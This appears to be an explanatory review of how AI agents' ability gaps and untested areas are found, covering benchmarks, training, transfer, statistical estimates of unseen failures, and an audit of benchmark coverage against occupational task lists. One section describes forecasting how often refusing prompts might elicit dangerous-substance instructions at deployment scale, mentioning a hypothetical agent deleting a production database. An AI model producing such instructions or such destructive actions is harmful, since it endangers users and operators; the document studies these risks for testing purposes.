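# Finding the gaps in what general-purpose AI agents can do, and whether learning in one domain closes gaps in others

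## What a coverage gap is, and how agents are trained and tested

A general-purpose AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, and that its maker offers for many kinds of task. Agents do expert work in some areas but fail in others at things most people find easy. Developers and researchers also test only part of the work that users give these agents. A "coverage gap" is either an area where an agent is weak or an area that nobody tests.

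The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's HAI institute, pairs a strong result in mathematics with a weak one in reading clocks. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school-age mathematicians, Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal, working in ordinary language within the 4.5-hour time limit. On ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, the best model in March 2026 was right 50.6% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. When people misread a clock, their median error was three minutes, while the models' median errors ranged from about one to three hours.

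The comparison is a little unfair because the best clock reader was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, not a Gemini system. But a single model can show the same split. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). It scored 53.6% on Humanity's Sixth Sense, where people scored 93.1%, according to the Russian news report *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026). That test includes questions such as whether a car will fit through the space between two parked ones. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness, a word that goes back to a study of consultants working with AI. Some now compute an index of it against a human baseline.

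Clock reading has improved quickly since people began to measure it. When Alek Safar launched ClockBench in September 2025, the best of eleven models read 13.3% of the clocks correctly. Illingworth (2026) reports in *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* that GPT-5.6 Sol Max had the top score a year later, at 66.7%. He thinks the gap narrowed because somebody made clock reading a benchmark. He notes that a clock face has a right answer and that anyone can generate as many labelled examples as they like. His explanation is plausible, but he offers no record of what the companies trained on, and the models may just have become better at interpreting images in general.

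This history raises two questions. The first is how to find an agent's weak areas, especially those nobody has thought to test. The second is whether training in other areas improves them or whether each needs its own training.

### Agents, harnesses, benchmarks and domains

A language model on its own only produces text. *Sapien* (2026), a paper on controlling what agents may do, describes how developers turn one into an agent. They give the model tools, which are functions that gather information (read an email) or change something (make a bank transfer). At each step of a loop, a control program called the harness gives the model the task and the history of tool calls and results, and the model either names the next tool call or ends the task. Examples of agents include the commercial personal assistants Muse and Gemini Spark and the open-source OpenClaw and Hermes.

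*OmniaBench* (2026), a test of general agents, models the same loop as a partially observable Markov decision process. At step *t* the environment has a true state *s<sub>t</sub>* that the agent cannot see, so the agent has to choose its action from the history *h<sub>t</sub>* of its observations and actions. For instance, an agent that manages bookings sees only what its tools have returned, not the whole booking system. If it misreads something early on, that mistake stays in the history on which every later step depends.

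Any score therefore reflects both the model and its harness. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra directed robot arms to stand three bottles upright. Modifying the control software, without changing the model, raised its successes from 5 of 10 attempts to 10 of 10 and cut the median time from 16.6 minutes to 4. *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, from the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, covers a simulated robot test in which the complete system put a block into a box in all four layouts tried. Without the stored history, it succeeded in two layouts, and in the other two it picked up the block and then repeated the same failing move. These samples are too small to establish the size of the effect, but they are reason to be wary of blaming the model for every failure.

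A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. ClockBench, for example, has 720 questions about 180 clock designs. According to its web page, *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, the questions involve reading the time (or recognising that the clock shows an impossible one), adding or subtracting time, rotating a hand and converting to another time zone.

Scoring an agent takes more care than scoring an answer. Anthropic's engineering post *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) distinguishes the transcript, the complete record of an attempt, from the outcome, the state of the environment afterwards. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The grader, which awards the score, can be a model with weaknesses of its own. For example, *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*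 (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and a program named ItsAboutTime read the clocks in computer-generated pictures. GPT-5.6 Sol Max, the best clock reader on ClockBench, still got a third of the faces there wrong, although generated clocks may well be easier to read.

A domain is a group of tasks that share subject matter, tools or setting, but researchers divide tasks into domains very differently. In PlanBench, a planning test that Stanford HAI describes, stacking blocks is one domain and transporting packages is another. *OmniaBench* has 22 broad and 101 narrower domains for consumer tasks, and 38 broad and 186 narrower ones for business tasks. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) reject the usual approach of choosing domains from official lists of occupations or by share of GDP. They test eleven domains in which they expect AI to earn the most, including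 chip design and quantitative trading, and deliberately leave out government, real estate and insurance. These choices affect which gaps a test can reveal. For example, an average over a broad domain can hide a narrow area where the agent nearly always fails.

### How developers train the model

Training usually begins with pretraining, in which the model processes an enormous body of text, often with images, and repeatedly predicts the next fragment. After each prediction, the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the correct continuation more likely. Most of the model's general knowledge comes from this stage.

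In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers continue training the model on example solutions written by people or by another model, and it learns to imitate them. The model does the same kind of prediction as in its earlier training, but on a much smaller and more selective set of data.

Reinforcement learning (RL) does not need example solutions. The model makes its own attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the training software raises the probability of whatever the model did in the successful ones. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reports that GPT-5.5 was trained on data from the public web, licensed sources, users and human trainers, and then trained with RL to reason before it responds. If every attempt at a task fails, RL has no successful behavior to reinforce.

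*Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, includes a general-agent stage that draws on 10,000 tasks in 1,000 artificial environments. Each environment has a database and about 35 tools that read from and write to it, and a fixed rule determines whether the agent passed. Before training, the developers removed every task that neither a strong teacher model nor the model in training ever solved. This filter removes broken tasks, but it also removes tasks that were too hard for both models, so it can leave a weak area without any training.

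### Ability gaps and test gaps

An ability gap is an area where an agent does much worse than its results in other areas, or people's results, would suggest. A test gap is an area that current benchmarks barely cover or don't cover at all. Either can occur without the other. For example, an agent may be excellent at insurance work, but *GDPx* would not show it.

| | The agent is strong | The agent is weak |
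|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks examine the area | Known strength (olympiad mathematics) | Known ability gap (analogue clocks today) |
| No benchmark examines the area | Strength that nobody has measured | Unforeseen weakness (analogue clocks before anyone wrote a test for them) |

Unforeseen weaknesses lie in the bottom right-hand cell, and a table of benchmark scores has no entry for them.

Clocks moved up out of that cell gradually. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* mentions a Chinese study, from about a year before ClockBench, in which GPT-4o scored 54.8% on a mixed category of dashboard tasks that included clocks and gauges. That result suggested a weakness but didn't separate clocks from the other tasks. In early 2025, researchers at the University of Edinburgh gave seven models 62 clock images, and the best model read 22.6% of them correctly. ClockBench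 followed about six months later. Models that people already used every day presumably had this weakness all along.

A good overall score gives little indication of which tasks a model fails. Claude Opus 4.6 led the Arena leaderboard, where people vote on pairs of model answers, in March 2026, but the same edition of Stanford HAI's survey lists its ClockBench score as 8.9%. Performance can also vary widely within a single benchmark. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduced ten household and industrial tasks for a simulated robot. Laurente-Ticong reports that all nine models earned full marks for walking through a warehouse, but none got a single item of laundry into the washing machine. Without the laundry and dishes tasks, the models would have looked much more capable, and the remaining scores would not have revealed these weaknesses.

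### Missing skill, missing knowledge and unreliable use

An agent can fail because it lacks a skill, because it lacks a fact, or because it has what it needs but doesn't use it consistently. Each cause needs a different fix, and a single score doesn't show which cause is responsible. To find the cause, experimenters have to change something about the task and see whether the failure goes away.

Models seem to lack the skill of reading a scene. Humanity's Sixth Sense attributes 94% of more than 8,500 wrong answers to vision errors and only 5% to faulty logic. Longer reasoning, averaging 4,000 tokens (fragments of text) per answer, did not help and sometimes lowered accuracy. If a model misses the relevant detail in the picture, it can't make up for that by reasoning longer.

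If an agent fails because it lacks knowledge, a hint should help. In the robot test that 华尔街见闻 covered, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it so awkwardly that the lift failed. After an added instruction on where to hold the pot, it lifted the pot steadily with both hands. The robot could evidently perform the movement. It is harder to say whether the model lacked the knowledge, because it may have "known" about handles and only needed a reminder. The test is also a single anecdote, so it is weak evidence either way.

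Reading eye charts is a much clearer example of a skill that varies with a model's mode and prompt. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) reports how often several models named the right direction for each of 61 symbols on a chart. Grok was right 64.1% of the time in its fast mode and 96.6% in its thinking mode. Claude, accessed through its API, scored 98.6% with a full prompt and 50.1% with a reduced one. A tester who used only the reduced prompt might have concluded that Claude could not read the charts. More reasoning does not always help, since GPT's score fell from 97.0% in fast mode to 93.3% in thinking mode.

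Sometimes the cause of a failure remains unclear. GPT-5 solved 21 of 45 block-stacking problems on PlanBench, and 12 of 45 when the testers scrambled the descriptions to disguise their structure. The model may be able to plan but have trouble with the odd wording, or it may have relied partly on the familiar wording to solve the original problems.

### Repeated attempts

Models give different answers on different runs, so researchers often let them try a task several times. Pass@k is the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in *k* attempts, and pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass^k is the share that it solves in every one of *k* attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then for a single task

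pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>k</sup>  and  pass^k = *p*<sup>k</sup>.

If an agent solves a task in 90% of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds (pass@4) is 1 − 0.1<sup>4</sup>, or 99.99%. The chance that all four succeed (pass^4) is 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or about 66%. Pass@4 is the relevant measure for a programmer who can check each result automatically and keep the one that works. A company whose agent answers customers cares about pass^4, because each customer gets only one attempt.

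Independence between attempts is a strong assumption. Suppose an agent always solves nine of ten tasks and never solves the tenth. Its accuracy, pass@4 and pass^4 are all 90%, because repeating a task never changes the result. An agent that solves each task 90% of the time has the same accuracy, but it is unreliable on every task rather than unable to do one of them. Researchers therefore also measure sampling coverage, which is pass@N at a large *N*, sometimes hundreds of attempts, to see which problems a model can solve at all.

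### Transfer and forgetting

Transfer is the effect of training in one domain on performance in another. It can be positive or negative. Forgetting is negative transfer in which training removes or suppresses an ability the model already had.

To measure transfer, experimenters need to keep training tasks separate from test tasks. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), a study of RL for agents, defines 𝓔<sup>train</sup> as the set of environments used in training and 𝓔<sup>eval</sup> as the set used in testing. A test is out-of-domain if the two sets share no environments, and in-domain if it stays within the kind of task the model trained on. Because few agent environments are public, the researchers trained on one at a time and tested on the rest.

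A test can use new examples without covering a new domain. In the humanoid test from Artificial Analysis, each model practises a task five times, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and then attempts the same task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. Success in those scenes is weak evidence of how well the model would do on tasks it has never tried.

In a 2025 experiment summarised by Stanford HAI, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned models on 5,000 artificial clock images. Their improvement on familiar clock styles did not carry over to real photographs or to clocks with distorted dials or thinner hands. An in-domain test alone would have made the gap appear to be closing.

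*Rufus-Air* reports more encouraging results from training in artificial tool environments. The model's pass@1 rose from 34.95% to 42.75% on MCP-Atlas, a separate test of tool use, and its score rose from 74.0% to 83.8% on Tau2-Retail, which simulates customer service for a shop. The developers interpret this as transfer of a general skill in handling tools, but the transfer is between similar tasks, since the training and both tests involve choosing and ordering tool calls.

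Some developers now combine finding gaps with training to close them. *Agent-World* (2026) describes a system that trains an agent by RL in many environments, runs diagnostic tasks to find where it is weak, and generates more training tasks in those areas. It reports improvements over strong baselines across 23 benchmarks. The diagnosis can only expose weaknesses in the kinds of task the system generates. Improvement across 23 benchmarks also does not by itself show which gains came from tasks targeting an area and which came from training in other areas.

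## What statistics can say about failures that have not been seen

An agent that completes all 300 tasks in a test may still have weaknesses, because a failure that occurs on one task in a thousand would probably not have come up. Statisticians can still calculate an upper limit on how often such an agent fails. Once some failures have occurred, they can also estimate how many kinds of failure the tests missed. These calculations hold only if the tasks resemble real use and somebody can recognise a failure.

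### What 300 clean tests allow

Let *p* be the agent's failure rate, and suppose the developer picks *n* tasks independently and at random from the work that users will give it. The chance of no failures is then (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. By convention, statisticians reject any value of *p* that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. The largest value they cannot reject satisfies

(1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, or *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

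When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. After 300 clean tests, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the agent fails on less than about 1% of tasks. An agent that failed 1% of the time or more would have had at most a 5% chance of passing all 300.

Ruling out rarer failures takes a lot more testing. A developer who wants to claim a failure rate below one in a million needs three million tests without a failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes a production database. If more than a billion people run agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure can happen many times.

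Now suppose that 5% of real use falls in a domain that is absent from the 300 tasks, such as insurance claims. The clean result limits the failure rate to 1% on the other 95% of use, but the agent might fail every insurance task. The limit for all use is therefore

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100% = 5.95%.

More tests of the same kind hardly help. Even 30,000 clean tests would only lower the limit to about 5.01% if none of them were insurance tasks. Adding 60 clean insurance tasks to the original 300 tests would lower it to 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 5% = 1.2%, although combining two 95% limits leaves only about 90% confidence in the result.

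A benchmark is unlikely to miss such a large domain by chance. If the developer had sampled tasks at random from actual use, the chance of drawing no insurance tasks in 300 would be 0.95<sup>300</sup>, or about one in five million. Benchmarks usually miss such domains because their designers choose tasks in some other way.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) gives a general version of this sum. If *B* is the share of use that falls in situations with too few examples, overall accuracy is (1 − *B*) × accuracy in well-covered situations + *B* × accuracy in the rest. The insurance calculation is the worst case for *B* = 5%, where accuracy in the rest is zero.

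### Estimating the types of failure still to come

When an agent has already failed a number of times, we can use how often each type of failure occurred to judge what the tests missed. If nearly all the failures are of types that have occurred repeatedly, there is probably little left to find, but if many types have occurred only once, there are probably others that have not occurred yet.

I. J. Good published a way to estimate the chance that the next observation is of a new type in 1953. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), it came out of his work with Alan Turing on codebreaking at Bletchley Park. The Good–Turing estimate is *f*<sub>1</sub>/*n*, where *f*<sub>1</sub> is the number of types seen exactly once and *n* is the number of observations. If testers sample 200 failures, sort them into 40 types and find that 18 types occur once, the chance that the next failure is of a new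 type is about 18/200, or 9%.

This works because the 200 failures came from the same source as any future one. If one of them is removed at random, the chance that its type doesn't occur among the other 199 is 18/200, since 18 of the failures are the only ones of their type. The next failure should have about the same chance of being a new type.

The 9% applies to failures, not tasks. If the 200 failures came from 2,000 tasks, the chance that the next task produces a new type of failure is about 18/2,000, or 0.9%.

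The estimate can be far off in a small sample. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz that, with confidence 1 − γ, the error is at most 1/*n* + 2.42√(ln(4/γ)/*n*). At 95% confidence, this limit is 36 percentage points for 200 failures, so the guarantee only rules out a true chance above about 45%. For 20,000 failures, the limit is under 4 points. Typical errors are smaller, because the guarantee covers every possible distribution of types.

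Another estimator, Chao1, gives a lower bound on the *number* of unseen types. Suppose type *i* turns up λ<sub>i</sub> times on average in a sample of this size, with the actual count following a Poisson distribution. The expected numbers of types seen zero times, once and twice are

*f*<sub>0</sub> = Σ e<sup>−λ<sub>i</sub></sup>,  *f*<sub>1</sub> = Σ λ<sub>i</sub>e<sup>−λ<sub>i</sub></sup>  and  *f*<sub>2</sub> = ½ Σ λ<sub>i</sub><sup>2</sup>e<sup>−λ<sub>i</sub></sup>.

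The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives *f*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> ≤ 2*f*<sub>0</sub>*f*<sub>2</sub>, so *f*<sub>0</sub> is at least *f*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup>/(2*f*<sub>2</sub>). If 6 of the 40 types occurred twice, at least 18<sup>2</sup>/(2 × 6) = 27 types remain unseen. The testers have therefore found at most 40 of 67 types, or 60%. Those 40 still account for about 91% of failures because the missing types are individually rare.

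The inequality holds for expected counts, so the estimate from one sample can be too high. It is also sensitive to small changes in the data. It would be 54 if 3 types had been seen twice, and 18 if 9 had. Chao1 is still popular because it doesn't require knowing how common the types are. *The Rest is Silence* (2025) applies it to music to estimate how much of a repertoire's vocabulary is missing from a collection.

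Both estimates depend on how finely the testers divide failures into types. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies Good–Turing to model outputs and notes that counting paraphrases as separate types inflates *f*<sub>1</sub> and therefore the estimate. Pal and colleagues found a similar effect in motion data from wearable sensors. Their estimated blind spot grew when they divided the data by sensor tilt and movement intensity as well as by activity, which raised the number of categories from 14 to 78. At a still finer division, about 95% of use fell in categories with fewer than five examples. With about 1,500 short recordings and such narrow categories, that figure was probably bound to be high.

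The estimates also weight all failures equally, however serious they are. A 9% chance of a new type of failure could refer to anything from a wrongly formatted date to the loss of a customer's money.

### Software testers' experience

Software testers had this problem long before AI agents existed. They often use a fuzzer, a program that generates huge numbers of inputs to try to make other software crash. If a fuzzer runs for a week without causing a crash, testers still need to know how safe the software is. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) answers this by treating testing as an ecological survey. Each input is treated as an animal, and its species is the path the input takes through the code, together with whether it causes a crash.

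Böhme ran a fuzzer named AFL on libjpeg-turbo, an image library that many browsers use. After 12 hours AFL had tried 63.6 million inputs and found 4,944 paths through the code, 447 of them only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore 447 in 63.6 million, or about 7 in a million. A new kind of crash would count as a new path, so the chance of finding one could be no higher. After another 12 hours only 95 paths had occurred once, and the estimate was below one in a million. AFL had still found no crashes after a week.

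Chao1 was less stable. From the counts at 12 hours, it estimates about 1,430 undiscovered paths and a total of about 6,370. After a week, AFL had found 5,392 paths, and Chao1 gave a total of 5,408. Chao1 is meant to give a lower bound, but its 12-hour total was nearly a thousand higher than its later estimate. A likely reason is that AFL does not sample at random, since it builds new inputs from old ones that reached something interesting.

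This adaptive sampling also made one of Böhme's forecasts of how much code the fuzzer would reach too low. He predicted from the first ten minutes that AFL would have executed 71.7% of the program's statements after fifteen minutes, but it had executed 83.3%. Most of his other forecasts for the library were within one percentage point. In tests on six programs, the estimates became more accurate as the number of inputs grew, even though the sampling was biased. However, the estimates apply only to inputs that AFL can produce from its starting files.

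### How many theorems does a model know?

The same mathematics can estimate abilities that a test did not reveal. In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) asked each of nine language models 30,000 times to name 20 mathematical theorems. They checked the names against Wikipedia and two mathematical reference sites, merged different names for the same theorem, and counted how often each theorem appeared. From these counts they estimated how many more theorems would appear with 100 times as many queries.

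The basic formula for the number of new items in *t* times as many observations is *tf*<sub>1</sub> − *t*<sup>2</sup>*f*<sub>2</sub> + *t*<sup>3</sup>*f*<sub>3</sub> − … . For *t* = 100, the terms are enormous and alternate in sign, so small chance variations in the counts would overwhelm the estimate. The researchers therefore used a smoothed version that shrinks the later terms and drops all those after the first six to ten.

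| Model | Theorems named | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo | 868 | 1,064 |
| Mistral 7B | 753 | 1,194 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 |

ChatGPT-4o named fewer theorems than ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo but has a higher estimated total, because more of the theorems it named appeared only rarely in its answers. The researchers think this ranking is right, since ChatGPT-4o had more training data. But the table also puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet far below Mistral 7B, a small and much weaker model. It is more likely that Claude kept repeating famous theorems in response to this prompt than that it knows fewer theorems. The method estimates how many theorems a model would name if it were given the same prompt many more times, and changing the prompt changed the results.

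Li and colleagues tested their method by hiding part of the responses and predicting how many new theorems the hidden part contained. The predictions were close, but the hidden part was never more than three times the size of the visible part, so the test doesn't show whether an extrapolation to 100 times the data would be accurate. The researchers also note that naming a theorem is different from understanding it.

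### From small tests to large deployments

Some clean tests are much closer to failure than others, a difference the rule of three doesn't account for. A prompt that has produced only refusals may still have a one-in-10,000 chance of producing dangerous instructions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this chance, called the elicitation probability, for each prompt in a small test. They then use the riskiest prompts to forecast how high this probability will be for the worst prompt in a much larger deployment.

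Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* reaches. The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For a broad class of distributions, it leads to the approximation

−log *Q*(*n*) ≈ *C n*<sup>−k</sup>,

where *C* and *k* are constants that the researchers fit to the ten riskiest prompts in the test. Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10<sup>−6</sup>, and one in 1,000 has at least 10<sup>−4</sup>. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The formula makes it shrink by another third for each further factor of ten, to 2.67 for one prompt in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000. A developer should therefore expect the worst of 100,000 prompts to succeed about 1.7% of the time, even though no prompt in a test of 1,000 came anywhere near that.

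Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models, using 100 to 1,000 prompts about making dangerous substances to forecast how risky the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value in 72% of cases and too low in 34%. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts was too low in 72% of cases. Most of these experiments calculated the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, which takes much less work than generating and checking full answers. In a smaller experiment with generated answers, the researchers predicted whether the riskiest prompt would succeed more than half the time, and were right in 75% of cases.

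A factor of ten is a wide margin, but useful to a developer whose only other evidence is that no failure occurred. The main limitation for finding gaps is that the researchers had to name the behavior in advance, so they can forecast rare failures of a known kind but could not have discovered that models misread clocks.

Several papers from 2026 extend this work. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* took 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests (7,725 prompts) and used a random 30% to forecast the risk in the other 70%. The forecasts were reliable, but a random split puts paraphrases of the same request on both sides, which makes forecasting easier than it would be for new requests. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* deals with probabilities between 10<sup>−5</sup> and 10<sup>−9</sup>, where ordinary sampling nearly always gives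 an estimate of zero. It introduces a way of scoring estimates that can handle zeros and penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

### Deciding when to stop testing

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit on the chance that the next task produces a type of failure not yet seen. The limit is designed for developers who keep checking the results as testing goes on.

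Repeated checking makes the rule of three unreliable. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing a given set of 300 tasks. But a developer who restarts the count after every failure will eventually get 300 clean tests in a row, and could then stop and announce a failure rate below 1%. Stopping when a Good–Turing estimate happens to be low is a similar mistake.

The solution uses an imaginary gambler who bets against the claim that the chance of a new type is still at least *u*. The gambler starts with one dollar. A task that reveals no new type multiplies the money by 1 + λ*u*, and a task that reveals one multiplies it by 1 − λ(1 − *u*), where λ is the size of the bet. If the claim is true, the gambler cannot expect to gain, and the chance of *ever* reaching 20 dollars is at most 5%. The developer can therefore reject the claim if the gambler reaches 20 dollars. For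 *u* = 1% and λ = 1, this takes just over 300 tasks in a row without a new type, almost the same number as the rule of three gives. The actual algorithm averages over many bet sizes and starting points, because early testing turns up many new types.

The researchers tried it on SWE-Chat, a collection of records from real use of coding agents. Their limit was tighter than a Good–Turing limit with a simple correction for repeated checking, and tighter even than an uncorrected one, which is valid only for a single look at the data. Of the methods here, this comes closest to measuring unforeseen weaknesses in agents.

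### When the tasks and the agent keep changing

The limit that Li, Hays and colleagues derived still assumes that the mix of tasks stays fixed. In practice it changes, because people try new things as agents improve and attackers adapt to each model. A test drawn from last year's user requests will therefore have few of the tasks that people only began to attempt this year. Li, Hays and colleagues have a version of their method that reweights test tasks when their mix differs from real use. Reweighting can correct for having too few insurance tasks, but it can't help if the test has no insurance tasks at all.

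OpenAI's deployment simulation estimates how often a model misbehaves on prompts like those in real use. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that these estimates become less precise when the misbehavior is very rare. Searching directly for failures finds more of them, but the results are not a random sample, so testers cannot use them in the Good–Turing formula.

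Another common problem is that the tests are not independent. If the 300 tests are 30 tasks with ten attempts at each, and the agent either always or never succeeds at a given task, the developer has the equivalent of 30 tests. The rule of three then gives a limit of 10% instead of 1%.

The calculations also assume that the agent stays the same. With a fixed agent and a fixed mix of tasks, the chance of meeting a new type of failure can only fall as testing continues. A new model, a new tool or a change to the harness can introduce types of failure that the old version never had, so the old counts no longer apply. Rerunning the same 300 tasks helps only if nobody has used them to improve the agent. A narrow fix is easier to account for. Li, Hays and colleagues let a developer treat a failure as already seen if an existing safeguard would deal with it. This is reasonable as long as the safeguard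 doesn't change the agent's other behavior.

Finally, somebody has to recognise the failures. This is easy when a program crashes, but an agent can produce a well-written report with a wrong number in it. If a grader catches a random half of all failures, 300 clean results only limit the failure rate to 2%. If the grader never catches a certain type of failure, no number of clean results limits how common that type is. For example, a grading model that misreads clocks may approve another model's misreadings. Unforeseen weaknesses are especially likely to be missed, since nobody has told the grader to look for them. Li, Hays and colleagues show how a developer can use a cheap AI judge for part of the grading, but some of the outputs still need correct labels.

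### Models with equal scores can have different weaknesses

Two models may do equally well on even a large random sample of today's tasks and still behave differently on tomorrow's. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out examples of the same kind as the training data. Developers can't use the test results to choose between these models, and which one they get may depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed, the number that sets the model's starting values.

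Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, with different random seeds. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The lower average shows that pixelation is hard for all the copies. The wider spread shows that they had learned different ways of recognising images, though these differences barely affected their scores on ordinary images. A copy's score on ordinary images was also a poor predictor of its score on the altered ones.

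They found the same thing in language models. They made 100 models for working out whom a pronoun refers to, starting from five separately pretrained versions of BERT, an early language model. All 100 scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. But the effect of choosing "he" or "she" on the answer tracked the actual share of women in each occupation much more closely in some models than in others, with correlations from 0.26 to 0.51.

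A larger image classifier with much more training data had the same problem. Its standard deviation was again 0.1 points on ordinary images, but 1.9 points on images with altered contrast. A developer who retrains an agent's model and gets the same benchmark score therefore cannot assume that its weaknesses are the same. The experiments are old and none involved agents, so the size of the effect today is uncertain.

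D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which check a model's behavior under a particular change that matters in practice. They tested ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The versions' performance varied more on those images than on the standard test. The researchers could see this only because they had thought to test a new type of camera.

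## How much of real work agent benchmarks examine

A developer can add insurance tasks to a test only after noticing they are missing. Comparing existing tests with a list of the work people do can reveal such gaps. The US Department of Labor keeps such a list, called O*NET, which describes occupations, the tasks each involves and the general activities many of them share.

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) used O*NET to audit 43 agent benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks. They included benchmarks in which the agent acts in an interactive environment, such as a web browser, and at least some tasks correspond to real work. The benchmarks include tests of programming, office work, use of shopping websites, travel planning and scientific research.

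### Labelling tasks by job and activity

The researchers classified the tasks by domain and by skill. The domain classification has 23 job families at the top (such as business and financial operations), then occupations (accountants), then individual tasks (preparing adjusting journal entries). The 743 occupations that involve computer use have 5,806 listed tasks. A skill here means a kind of work activity. The skill classification has four broad categories (taking in information, interacting with others, mental processes and work output), which divide into nine groups and then 41 activities.

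GPT-5 labelled each task by reading its instructions and choosing every branch of the two classifications that applied. To save money, the researchers had it label only 10,288 tasks. They sampled the larger benchmarks in batches of five tasks until further batches added few new categories. WorkArena, an office-software test with 16,833 tasks, contributed 300, the same number as many much smaller benchmarks. The results therefore describe the variety of benchmarks better than they describe the whole pool of tasks.

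Human annotators then checked some of the labels. The main text describes two annotators and 90 examples, with agreement of 90.9% on domains and 89.3% on skills. The appendix describes three annotators and 20 examples from each benchmark, with agreement of 92% on domains and 93% on skills. These may be two checks or two accounts of the same one, but either way the labels seem to be right about nine times in ten. Some disagreements have no correct answer, since a task like building a music recommendation system could belong to media or to computing.

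Coverage is the share of branches that at least one task matches:

*c*(𝓔, *T*) = |φ(𝓔)| / |*P*(*T*)|,

where φ(𝓔) is the set of branches that the tasks 𝓔 match, and *P*(*T*) is the set of all branches in classification *T*. Together, the 43 benchmarks cover 56.5% of the domain classification and 85.4% of the skill classification. Wang and colleagues explain the difference by pointing out that a single task can use many general activities, such as getting information and analysing data, while belonging to a narrow occupational area.

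### What counts as covered

These percentages are almost certainly shares of O*NET's broadest categories, not of all the work it lists. The domain figure exactly matches 13 of 23 job families, and the skill figure matches 35 of 41 activities. The paper doesn't state this, but the inference is strong. Only 24 of the 1,001 possible values from 0.0% to 100.0% correspond to multiples of 1/23, and all 44 domain figures in the results (one per benchmark and the total) are among them. If the researchers had counted the 5,806 listed tasks, the figures would have been spread across the range.

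| Benchmark | Domain coverage | Likely fraction | Skill coverage | Likely fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval (work in many occupations) | 47.8% | 11/23 | 58.5% | 24/41 |
| Remote Labor Index (freelance projects) | 21.7% | 5/23 | 17.1% | 7/41 |
| SWE-bench (fixing software) | 13.0% | 3/23 | 17.1% | 7/41 |
| TravelPlanner (planning trips) | 8.7% | 2/23 | 44.4% | 4/9 |
| All 43 | 56.5% | 13/23 | 85.4% | 35/41 |

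The appendix has another table of coverage figures, in which GDPval reaches 77.0% of domains. Those figures are Chao1 estimates used to check the sampling, so they can't be compared with the main results.

TravelPlanner shows how much the choice of level matters. Its skill score and those of two other benchmarks match a whole number of ninths but not of forty-firsts, so the researchers seem to have counted these three at the level of the nine groups. If TravelPlanner's tasks involve one activity in each of four groups, its coverage at the finer level would be 4/41, or 9.8%. Its reported skill coverage is slightly higher than WebArena's, although TravelPlanner tests only trip planning and WebArena involves several kinds of website.

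Measured coverage of domains also depends on how broadly they are grouped. GDPval draws its tasks from 44 occupations, about 6% of the 743 that involve computers, but those occupations span nearly half of the job families. The 6% figure is more useful to a developer looking for untested work.

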